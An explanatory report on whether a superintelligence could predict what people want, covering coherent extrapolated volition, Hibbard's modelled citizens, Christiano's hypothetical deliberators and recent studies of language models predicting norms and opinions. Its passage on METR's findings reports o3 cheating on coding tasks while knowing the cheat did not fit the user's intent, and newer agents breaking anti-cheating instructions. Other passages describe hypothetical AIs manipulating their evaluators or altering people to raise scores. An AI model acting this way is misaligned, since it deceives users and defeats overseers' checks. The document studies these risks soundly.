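# Can a superintelligence predict people and the world well enough to know what people want?

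## What does it mean to predict what people want?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers use the word loosely, and *What good superintelligent AI* (2025) notes that its meaning varies with context. This report assumes that a superintelligence still obeys physics, has finite computation, and learns only from the evidence that reaches it, because treating it as all-knowing would settle every question about prediction by definition.

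Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Many plans for aligning a superintelligence give part of that work to the machine. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the machine has to find out and choose actions whose results people would judge to be good. These plans assume that the machine can predict those judgements. It may have to predict them over a long horizon, which is the time between a prediction and the event or judgement it is about. The horizon is minutes for a prediction about whether someone will enjoy the next song, but it could be eighty years for a prediction about whether a town will be glad it built a dam. Most of the people who will judge the dam then have not been born yet.

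"Predicting what people want" can refer to four different tasks. A system might predict what a person will do or say, how they will judge an outcome when it comes, or how they would judge that outcome after learning more and thinking it over. It might also try to infer what they want, which nobody observes directly and which their choices and judgements only partly express. In ordinary life, the four tasks give the same answer so often that people use the word "want" for all of them.

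### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) uses a short story to distinguish the answers. Fred has two closed boxes, and exactly one of them holds a diamond. He wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box. The person he is asking knows that the diamond is in box B.

A good model of Fred's behaviour would predict that he says "box A". Giving him box A would satisfy his literal request, but most people feel that it would not help him. Yudkowsky explains what is wrong in four ways. First, Fred would be disappointed when he opened box A and would have been happier opening box B. Second, he would predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently. Third, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named box A only because he thought it was that box. Fourth, he would have chosen box B if he had known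 where the diamond was.

These complaints are about different things. Disappointment and regret are Fred's judgements of an outcome after it happens, and a bystander can watch for them. The claim about what he would have chosen is about a hypothetical Fred who knew more. The remark about the box containing the diamond is about the desire behind his request.

In Yudkowsky's version, everything except Fred's behaviour favours box B. Small changes to the story would make the rest disagree with each other. Suppose box A holds a good glass copy of the diamond, and Fred opens it and goes home happy. His judgement of the outcome now favours box A, but he would still take box B if he knew about the glass. Or suppose the diamond came from a mine that uses child labour. Fred wants the diamond now, but he would leave both boxes shut if he knew where it came from. Whether the informed choice is what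 Fred "really" wants is a philosophical question that no amount of predictive power can answer.

Yudkowsky calls Fred's actual request his "decision", and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along. Getting from the decision to the volition takes extrapolation, which means predicting what a person would want if, for example, they knew more or thought longer. Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation goes by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The extrapolation to box B is short, because Fred would agree as soon as someone told him.

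At a medium distance, a person would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious in retrospect. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Fred's true motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, despite Fred's decision and stated reason.

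If a person's wants are extrapolated far enough, the present person would find the answer incomprehensible. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, he would need years of teaching before he could say what his volition implies about the program code of a benevolent AI. He would also have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible Freds would come out of that education with different programs. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability in a person's extrapolated wants "spread". He uses "muddle" for wants that contradict themselves, as with someone who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. The same essay extends the idea from Fred to everyone as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI act on what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and had grown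 up farther together.

Yudkowsky does not recommend that people treat each other this way. He thinks a friend who wants to help should go only as far as Fred would readily agree to, since humans extrapolate badly and are too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. The case for letting a machine go further depends on the claim that it can predict what Fred would want much better than humans can.

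That claim is hard to test, because the four tasks differ in how anyone could find out that a prediction was wrong. We can check a prediction of behaviour by waiting to see what the person does. We can also wait to see how someone judges an outcome, but only for the outcome that happens. We can check a prediction of an informed or reflective judgement if it requires only a little more information or thought, for example by telling Fred the fact and asking him again. If it requires far more, nobody will ever run the experiment. Predictions of wants are even harder to check, because the evidence for wants is behaviour and testimony, and different sets of wants can lead to the same behaviour. A system could therefore build up an excellent record of predicting what people do and say without anyone learning how well it predicts their wants or the judgements they never get to make.

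### Hibbard's claim and Muehlhauser's reply

In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), an exchange of letters, Bill Hibbard bluntly stated the assumption that a superintelligence could do all this. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities. Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was writing to Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute. That research group, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had published Yudkowsky's essay. Hibbard thought Muehlhauser was too gloomy about machines learning human values. He wrote that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence is "sufficiently intelligent to learn human values".

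His main reason is that human values are part of the world, so an accurate model of the world includes them. He had in mind AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, predicts what comes next from the weighted mixture, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Its observations include people's behavior. People act partly on their values, so a program that predicts their behavior well will contain something that functions as those values.

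The argument is sound for an ideal learner with enough of the right data, but weaker for any machine that someone could build. AIXI needs unlimited computation. A finite system has to devote more computation to some parts of the world than to others, so it may model values inaccurately even though they are part of the world. The data are also more useful for some of the four tasks than for others. They record what people did and said, but not the judgements people would have reached after reflection they never carried out. A learner has to infer those judgements from what the data show about how people think and change their minds.

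Hibbard also had two simpler arguments for his view. The first was that humans get good at knowing what other humans value by living close to them for a long time, so a much more intelligent machine should be able to do the same. The second compared values with grammar, and the comparison has held up well. Linguists had spent generations writing down rules of language, but programs built on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real usage worked better. Perhaps people cannot write down their values for the same reason, and perhaps statistical learning would work for values too.

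He saw several difficulties with the task. A person's preferences often break the laws of probability, so no utility function (a rule that gives each possible outcome a numerical score) can represent them. Preferences also change with experience; as he put it, "propaganda works". A machine serving more than one person has to combine their different preferences somehow. He thought the hardest problem was that some groups want others subjugated, and a designer would have to exclude those wishes. But he worried most about an AI that knows the values of its rich and powerful owners perfectly well and dominates everyone else on their behalf.

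Muehlhauser conceded that superintelligent machines capable of destroying humanity would be capable of learning human values, if the request to learn and maximise them is coherent at all. But he added that "capability does not imply motivation". He argued that a vast number of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to wipe out humanity in passing, and that building the first one to learn human values and act on them is like getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant.

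His proviso about coherence turned out to matter as much as the slogan. Hibbard and Muehlhauser agreed that a machine could learn human values, but they had different things in mind. When Hibbard pressed him to explain the difficulty, Muehlhauser asked what "human values" refers to. It might mean whatever the brain's reward system encodes, or some extrapolation of people's values, in which case somebody has to say which extrapolation. Hibbard held that any reasonable summary of human values would rate human extinction as close to the worst possible outcome. Muehlhauser replied that some people, on philosophical grounds, would prefer a painless end to all beings that can suffer. Hibbard answered that this view does not accurately express human values, since natural selection made humans want to survive and reproduce. Muehlhauser asked whether he meant only the basic drives that evolution left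 in people or also the conclusions they reach by abstract reasoning, and Hibbard closed the exchange without answering.

The slogan separates a question about capability, whether a superintelligence could predict people well enough to know what they want, from a question about goals, what it would do with that knowledge. Alignment may well need the capability, because even a machine with kind aims will hand Fred the wrong box if it misjudges what he wants. But a machine with the full capability could use it to serve Fred, to swindle him, or for purposes unrelated to him. The capability is therefore worth studying on its own, as long as nobody mistakes a favourable answer for a solution to alignment.

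### What language models changed

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can clearly predict a good deal about what people value, which no known machine could do in 2012. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 555 Americans rated how appropriate various acts are in various settings, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was asked to estimate the average rating for each of 555 such scenarios, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. The comparison slightly favoured the model, because it was asked to guess the average while the participants gave their own opinions. Models are also less accurate about some things than others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural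 variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) describes a similar comparison across 90 societies, in which four models, all since superseded, estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Both studies concern what groups of people say, on average, about situations described in a line of text. This is the easiest part of the subject to study, and it is very different from predicting one person's considered judgement of a life they have not yet lived.

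Still, the results forced people to restate the old argument. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) divided it into understanding human values, specifying them in a form that others can use, and caring about them. An AI that only understood them might lie about them or keep silent. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered when asked, and in Barnett's opinion it told good outcomes from bad nearly as well as an ordinary person. He took this as real progress on specification, which MIRI's researchers had described as hard, but said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values.

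Yudkowsky replied in the comments under Barnett's essay that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would give a thumbs-up. He wrote that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's predictive model. He has since made the same point in a note at the top of an older essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. That essay describes a wish-granting device that gets a man's mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up, and many readers took the moral to be that machines would fail to understand people. In the note, from May 2024, Yudkowsky rejects that reading and says that the complexity of human values affects how much one has to get a superintelligence to want, but does not limit what it could predict.

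Another commenter on Barnett's essay objected that you can also get a decent opinion about right and wrong by calling a random phone number, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. The reply was that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be built into the system and follow its reasoning as it happens. This reply has some force, because building the model in makes its knowledge of right and wrong easier to use, but something still has to make the system use that knowledge.

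Knowledge may also make the right motivation easier to instil. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that today's models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early in their development. Natural selection could never aim human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept, but AI developers do not face that obstacle. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, and argues only that early understanding makes the motivation more likely. Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He allows that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises in the ordinary way. Developers treat good conduct as a goal of its own, in addition to knowledge. Anthropic, for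 example, asks its Claude models to be honest and act "according to good values".

AI models have already correctly predicted what a user wants and then done something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found OpenAI's o3 cheating on programming tasks to get a higher score. METR took one of o3's plans to cheat and asked the model ten times whether it fitted the user's intention. o3 answered "no" every time. A better model of the user would not have helped with this plan, although misunderstanding was part of the problem on some other tasks, where o3 reliably judged its cheating to be what the user wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that newer agents sometimes break an instruction against cheating while citing that instruction in their reasoning.

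## Why would an aligned superintelligence need to predict human evaluations?

Most software that serves people well asks them what they want. A navigation app offers three routes, and a driver who picks a bad one can pick another the next day. Asking works because the driver has made similar trips before, sees the result within an hour and loses little by a mistake. A system deciding whether to dam a valley has none of these advantages. The people it could ask have never lived beside the dam, most of the people who will live beside it haven't been born, and nobody can restore the valley once it is flooded.

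A planning system would also compare far more possible futures than real people could evaluate one by one (Hibbard 2015, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*), so it could not ask them about each one. People could instead write down their values in advance, but they are bad at this. Hibbard bases this claim on a survey of psychology by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. In one experiment he cites from the survey, men looked at photographs of two women and said which face they preferred. The researchers then handed them the chosen photograph, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the other one. Many of the men then explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact turned down. If people can be wrong about a choice they have just made, they may not be reliable guides to what they want in the long term.

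A system could forecast the outcome and let people look at it before anything irreversible happens. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. He worried that people from an earlier time would be poor judges of a later one. If Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, many would have been appalled, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Any good future will probably contain something that horrifies people today, and a veto based on first impressions would block it. Yudkowsky left open whether a safe design needs a Last Judge anyway. But the example explains why so many designers want the judgement a person would reach after coming to understand an outcome, rather than their first reaction to it. Usually the only way to get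 that judgement is to predict it.

### The goal as a formula

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote this goal down compactly in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on a website of explanatory articles. Let w be a possible world, meaning a whole course of events. Then

U(w) = how good a person would judge w to be, after idealised reflection

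and the system should choose the action a that gives U the highest expected value:

E[U(w) | do(a)] = Σ P(w | do(a)) × U(w)

P(w | do(a)) is the probability that world w results if the system does a, and the sum is over all worlds that could result.

Some invented numbers for the dam show how the two parts interact. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the dam brings cheap power and steady harvests, an outcome the townspeople would score at 0.8 after reflection, and a 10% chance that it bursts, which scores 0. Leaving the valley alone scores 0.6. The dam's expected score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the system builds it. Now suppose the chance of a burst is the same, but the system is unsure how much the townspeople would come to mind losing the valley, and thinks they are as likely to score the good outcome at 0.4 as at 0.8. The average is 0.6, so the dam's expected score falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54,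 and the system leaves the valley alone.

So the system needs two forecasts. For P, it has to predict rainfall, concrete, electricity prices, and what people will do once the dam is built. For U, it has to predict a judgement nobody will ever make, because no townsperson will spend years studying every possible future of the valley. The example also shows that the system can act without knowing U exactly, as long as its uncertainty about U is sensible.

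Christiano prefers a variant, U′(a), defined as how good the imagined person would judge action a to be after idealised reflection. Actions are "close to home", while whole worlds are so large and strange that a person might become someone quite different in the time it took to evaluate one. The variant also lets the reflecting person settle what do(a) ought to mean, which decision theorists dispute. It still requires forecasting. A person cannot judge a dam well without knowing whether it will burst, so the reflection now has to include working out the consequences. Christiano thinks this is a modest demand, since the reflection only needs to be as far-sighted as the AI itself. If the AI cannot foresee that people will like some remote effect of the dam, that effect cannot guide its choice anyway. He does not claim that U′ is easier to compute than U.

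Both versions turn a person's judgement into a single number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumption, which it finds in most approaches to alignment, that a utility function or something like it models human preferences well. Yudkowsky had conceded in 2004 that human psychology does not work by utility functions. Hibbard defends utility functions on the grounds that they can represent any preferences that cover every pair of outcomes and never form a cycle, and that preferences without those properties may not determine a best outcome to aim for.

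People's preferences are sometimes circular. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helpful friend could still see which they pick when offered all three, let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous, or work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. In the last case, the friend is again predicting a reflective judgement, on a small scale.

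### Coherent extrapolated volition

The formula leaves "idealised reflection" undefined. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an attempt to define it for everyone at once.

Yudkowsky's definition changes the person in four ways. They know more, as Fred would if he knew which box held the diamond. They think faster, which Yudkowsky illustrates with someone who plans to get a banana using an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. They are more the people they wish they were, which removes Fred's plan to kill Steve. And they have grown up farther together. A person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out very differently from one who argued with friends, so the extrapolation has to include people influencing each other. CEV also counts only those desires that a person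 would want it to count.

Each of these changes adds to what the system has to predict. Yudkowsky admits that predicting social interaction in the real world is probably intractable, though he thinks predicting an individual's volition is no easier. He proposes that the system estimate how uncertain its extrapolation is and act on the parts with little uncertainty.

A person's extrapolated wants carry less weight if they are unpredictable, muddled, or too distant for the person to understand today. The unpredictability, called spread, can have several causes. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, the outcome may depend on quantum randomness, on facts the system lacks, or on calculations nobody can finish. More data would help with missing facts and more computing power with some of the calculations, but neither would help with the randomness. Extrapolating a person's wish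 to be better can increase or reduce spread. It can increase spread if they cannot decide what kind of person to become, because thousands of later choices depend on that decision. It can reduce spread if they are torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City but might, if they were a nicer person, predictably move to Australia.

Wants count for more in CEV when they are strong, clear and widely shared. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. In Arbital's later account, the system leaves things alone where people's extrapolated wants disagree. It should stop an AI from turning people into paperclips, since nearly everyone would presumably object, but it should not interfere with pizza toppings, since people would disagree about those.

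Yudkowsky also wanted uncertainty to weaken "do this" instructions much faster than "don't do that" instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Part of the argument is that insisting on one of a thousand possible futures rules out 999, while a prohibition may rule out only one. A mistaken warning therefore usually does less harm than a mistaken command. The rule is less convincing when inaction has irreversible consequences. For example, people can die if a predicted objection delays a vaccine during an epidemic.

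If spread and muddle grow too large, the system leaves the question open and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown. Yudkowsky also says that if human moral judgement were beyond the reach of any machine, the attempt would fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly", because the system would find that it could not predict people. This rule is sensible for a system that can detect when its predictions are bad, but one that was very confident in a mistaken model of people would find little spread and proceed.

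Prediction also lets CEV correct its designers. Yudkowsky writes that if people scream, the rules change, and "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." The same mechanism could end the project. If people's extrapolated volition is that no machine should act on it, the system shuts down in an orderly way or replaces itself with whatever they would want instead.

He regarded the details as unsettled. In the essay itself, he says that part of it went out of date within two days. He came to see the rules about how much agreement each kind of action needs as features of a pleasant world to live in, which people might choose later. He thought that fixing these rules in the starting program could make it too hard to repair the programmers' mistakes.

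Arbital's account of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) limits the extrapolation to what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, understood themselves better, and had somewhat more self-control. It warns against giving this goal to the first advanced AI. Phrases such as "know more" are complicated and full of value judgements, so a CEV system would probably have to be built on another system that already understood what its makers meant. The first AI should do a limited task, and CEV could come later, once people can trust themselves to align a machine with a very complicated goal.

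Even a superintelligence that predicted everyone's volition perfectly would still need a way to combine those volitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that imagined delegates bargain, and that if they fail to agree, one of them chosen at random decides everything. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with finding the flaw in this proposal. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, everyone else can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. The cruel 1% could then demand control of everything in return for not carrying out the worst. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random choice as a starting point.

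### Christiano's hypothetical deliberator

Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for the wider family of ideas that give an AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a list of values. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of finding out what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. CEV belongs to this family, but Yudkowsky's description of it is not precise enough to program. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) aimed to give a definition precise enough to write as code.

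He starts with an emulation of a human brain, a model detailed enough to think as that person would. The definition places the emulated person in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and lets them deliberate for as long as they need. The AI's goal is whatever values they finally settle on. All of this can be written as a program that would produce the answer if it ran for an extremely long time, but nobody will run it. The AI has to work out what it can about the answer and act so as to score well on it.

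Some quantities in mathematics are also easy to define but infeasible to compute directly, such as the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody could list them all, but mathematicians can accurately estimate that there are roughly 4 × 10⁹⁷ because they have proved a theorem about how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Nobody has a theorem about what a person would conclude after a million years of thought, so an AI would have to rely on what it had learned from people thinking for minutes, days and decades.

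Christiano said the proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not offer it as an adequate solution to the control problem.

Critics objected that predicting such a long deliberation exactly may be computationally infeasible, and that it is hard to define an approximately right prediction. A mistake about whether animals can suffer could be a catastrophe, while one about pizza toppings hardly matters, so judging how close a prediction comes already requires knowing a good deal about what is valuable. Christiano replied that the AI treats the answer as unknown, assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and picks the action with the highest expected score, as with the dam, so it never has to present an approximate answer as the real one. This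 avoids having to define "approximately right", but the AI's choices then depend on those probabilities, which can't be checked against the deliberation's result because the deliberation never takes place.

Another objection is that the AI might influence what the hypothetical deliberator decides, even though the deliberator exists only in a definition and receives nothing from the real AI. If the deliberator considers how the AI would respond to each possible answer, its answer depends on what the AI is like. An AI that understood this might behave in whatever way led the deliberator to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. The obvious safeguard is for the deliberator to take no input from the AI and not simulate it. But a deliberator with immense resources may come to see good reasons to study the AI that will carry out its decision, and could then drop the safeguard.

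The conclusions also may not deserve this much authority. Long isolation could distort a person in ways that no one has thought to guard against, and reflection that starts a little differently might lead to different conclusions. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that this kind of indeterminacy counts against treating an idealised self as the standard.

### Hibbard's modelled citizens

Hibbard's design, from the first version of his book in 2014, omits the long deliberation and gets its judgments from models of ordinary living people.

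He wants to avoid a circular problem, in which an AI needs to be powerful to learn human values but needs to know human values before it is safe to make it powerful. So he divides the work between two systems. The first only observes, and it learns partly from the conversations of many separate assistants. Each assistant deals with one person, so that none builds a model of society that it could exploit. The first system also watches people deal with each other and the physical world. It then finds the model of the world that best explains all these observations, taking into account how plausible each candidate was initially, reports that model, and stops.

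The second system acts. It uses the model to predict the histories that each action might lead to, and puts every history before the modelled people, each of whom scores it from 0 to 1. Hibbard averages the scores over people and then over histories:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × (1/N) × Σ u_d(z)

Here h is the record of what the system has seen and done up to some future time, z is a course of events that fits that record, N is the number of people, and u_d(z) is the score the model of person d gives z. The first sum runs over histories and the second over people. Engineers don't need to understand how the model represents anyone's mind, because the system questions the modelled people in ordinary language.

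In Hibbard's first version, models of people as they will be in the future score that future. The system could then raise its score by altering people, since they are part of the world it acts on. Hibbard illustrates this with an AI that gives up helping a man and operates on his brain instead. In the corrected version, the judges are models of people as they are today, so changing people in the future doesn't change the judges. The system gives each model an interactive tour of the predicted future, with sight and sound, until the model gives a score.

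He blocks several other loopholes the same way. He assigns a score of 0 for anyone who has died in the predicted future, so the system cannot raise the average by letting discontented people die. People who do not exist yet have no score, so the system has no reason to create a population that is easy to please. Parents or guardians answer for small children. He also gives more weight to a gain for someone with a low score than to the same gain for someone with a high one.

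Hibbard's judges are much easier to predict than Christiano's deliberator, since they only take a tour and give a score. But they are as ignorant as people are today. If Fred's tour never goes near the mine his diamond came from, his score will not reflect the child labour there, and somebody or something has to decide where the tour goes. Hibbard accepts that looking at a life tells you less than living it, though he expects people generally to recognise a catastrophe when they see one. He also did not want the AI to serve today's values forever, just as we would not want to live by the prejudices of past centuries, so he has it relearn people's values at regular intervals.

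He acknowledges that the physical world is too unstable to predict perfectly and that no computer that fits in this universe could evaluate his equations exactly, so a real system would have to sample histories and use simplified models. He takes some confidence from long-married couples, who can predict each other's tastes and finish each other's sentences. This comparison supports him on everyday matters, but it is much weaker evidence for predictions about futures unlike anything either spouse has ever talked about.

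### Christiano's second version

Christiano later doubted that an AI capable of gaining power would necessarily be able to reason about a definition as abstract as the one he gave in 2012. He also worried, though less, that the definition relied on hypothetical people very unlike real ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 ARC report he wrote with colleagues, gives a new version that relies on predictions a capable AI should be able to make anyway.

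Most of the report is about how to train an AI to answer plain factual questions honestly when it knows things that people don't. For example, a security system might know that a thief has taken a diamond and tampered with the camera, while the people watching the screen see the diamond still in place. But "How good will the consequences of this action be?" is not a plain factual question. To decide whether some alien form of life matters morally, for instance, people might need concepts they don't have yet.

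The person using the AI judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours and never answers the large question. Suppose the AI is considering whether to lock a door, and the user will have eaten by tomorrow in one case but missed a meal in the other. The user would rather leave further decisions to the version of themselves who has eaten, H1. H1 then chooses someone to trust with the next step, H2, who chooses H3, and so on. Each of them can pick a slightly later self or somebody wiser. The present user can actually make only the first choice, so the AI has to predict the others. After many steps, the chain reaches a person who has learned enough to judge the far future, and the AI now takes the action it predicts that person would like best.

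The report argues that the AI can leave nearly all of its predictions about future people vague. It does not need to know what people a thousand years from now will think about any particular topic. It needs to keep people safe, gather resources and keep options open for them while they work out what they want, and for that it only has to foresee that future people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless. The report adds that any AI seeking power for itself would have to reason about a similar chain, in which it gains resources for future copies of itself, which use them to gain more. If hostile AIs can reason that far ahead, a friendly AI of equal ability should be able to as well. If none can, people lose less by having an AI that focuses on the nearer future.

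The argument depends on some generous assumptions listed in the report. Keeping people safe and fairly happy has to be relatively easy even while the AI pursues complicated plans, and people have to be content with AI systems that mostly wait. The people in the chain also have to be basically reasonable, since each handover can introduce a small error and the errors may add up. The report's answer is that people already take this risk in ordinary life, because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, and they hope the person they eventually become will have good judgement.

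A 24-hour check will also miss slow or subtle influence, because no single day would look wrong. The report's example is a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, that leads someone to devote their life to making paperclips five years later. As a defence, the report proposes that the AI compare many possible futures that look equally good to the person beforehand. If the person ends up loving paperclips only in the future with that advertisement, the AI should distrust the result. But the report also gives a counterexample, in which people can think clearly only in one kind of atmosphere. If the AI compared futures with many different atmospheres, sanity would look like the odd result. The AI would therefore need some further sense of which conditions suit human thinking. Like Hibbard, the report has people outside the world in question judge it, so that the AI gains nothing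 by making that world's inhabitants easy to please.

A critic of the proposal objected that the chain might lead to people in a very improbable world, and that an AI that is good at predicting likely futures may be poor at predicting that one. Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates as similar as possible to the people who will really exist, and that the AI would reason about them very abstractly, without being able to predict any of their statements in detail. He raised another problem himself in the same discussion. Delegates who have grown wiser may realise that the AI made a bad decision long before, but if they say so, the AI will choose a different path and they will never exist, so they might prefer to keep quiet. He thought it was not really clear how to handle this.

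## How well does AI predict people's judgements now?

Hibbard's design shows predicted futures to models of living people, and Christiano's chain of delegates starts by predicting what one user would choose tomorrow. Researchers already build crude models of this kind. Some build digital twins, which are AI models given data about one person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Others use a language model to predict how a whole group would answer. In nearly all of this work, the model predicts answers that people have already given, so the forecast horizon is about zero.

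### Averages across groups

Group averages are easier to predict than individual answers, because people's quirks partly cancel out. GPT-4.5's success with everyday norms was in predicting averages, and language models also predict the average results of experiments well. In a survey experiment, researchers might show a message about a tax to a randomly chosen half of a sample and show the other half nothing. The difference between the two halves' average answers is the message's effect. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 476 such effects and 105,165 American participants. They had GPT-4, released in 2023, answer as a representative sample of Americans would. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, on a scale where 1 means two sets of numbers move together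 perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Human forecasters did no better. The correlation stayed high for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply reproducing results it had been trained on.

A model's predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 5, 10 and 20, the correlation is a perfect 1. GPT-4's predicted effects were systematically too large. Such errors hardly matter to someone choosing the best of three messages, but a system that weighs one town's gain from a dam against another town's loss needs accurate sizes too.

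Language models also do worse when several causes act together. *The AI interviewer* summarises a project that used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a fee might anger customers only if it comes as a surprise. The same review cites a success rate of about 78% on 276 economics field experiments, which take place in ordinary life.

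*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests two recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, alongside a small specialised system that runs on a laptop. It measures error as the share of predicted answers that would have to move to a different option to match the real distribution. On new questions, the error was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 3.7% for Opus 5 and 4.7% for the small system. But the ranking reversed when the task was to predict the direction in which groups differ from each other. The small system was right 84.3% of the time, Opus 5 82.9% and Opus 5.5 80.9%, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary statistical model based on demographics.

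The same work shows that much of this accuracy comes from knowing the country as a whole. On one set of questions, the small system's error was 4.5%, while giving every group the national figure produced an error of 5.6%. Knowing about the groups therefore reduced an already small error by only about a fifth.

Bigger models are usually better at predicting people's judgements. *SimBench* (2025) compared 45 language models on 20 datasets of group responses and found that scores rose steadily as models grew, although even the best had limited ability. It also found that the standard training that makes models helpful and well behaved conflicts with reproducing a diversity of opinions, which makes it harder for one system to do both.

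*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center test in which simulated people, called digital twins, estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with real ones in 14 races in the November 2026 American midterms. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the simulated polls and 6.4 for same-day averages of real polls, on a measure that gives extra weight to large errors. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had a financial interest in the result. Still, an election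 is a better test than most, because nobody could have known the outcome when the polls came out.

### Digital twins of 1,784 people

Predicting individuals is much harder, as *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) showed. The team, mostly at Columbia University, used an existing panel of Americans who had each spent about 145 minutes, over four waves, answering more than 500 questions. Of these, 279 came from personality tests, 85 measured cognitive abilities and 14 covered demographic facts such as age, income, religion and party. The rest dealt with economic preferences, prices and classic experiments on biased thinking. To make a digital twin of each person, the researchers put that person's whole record, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

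They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered 164 outcomes to measure, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or how they felt about algorithms that screen job applicants. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart.

The main score, accuracy, is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. The researchers also calculated a correlation for each question, which shows whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. They compared the full twins with three simpler methods:

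| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

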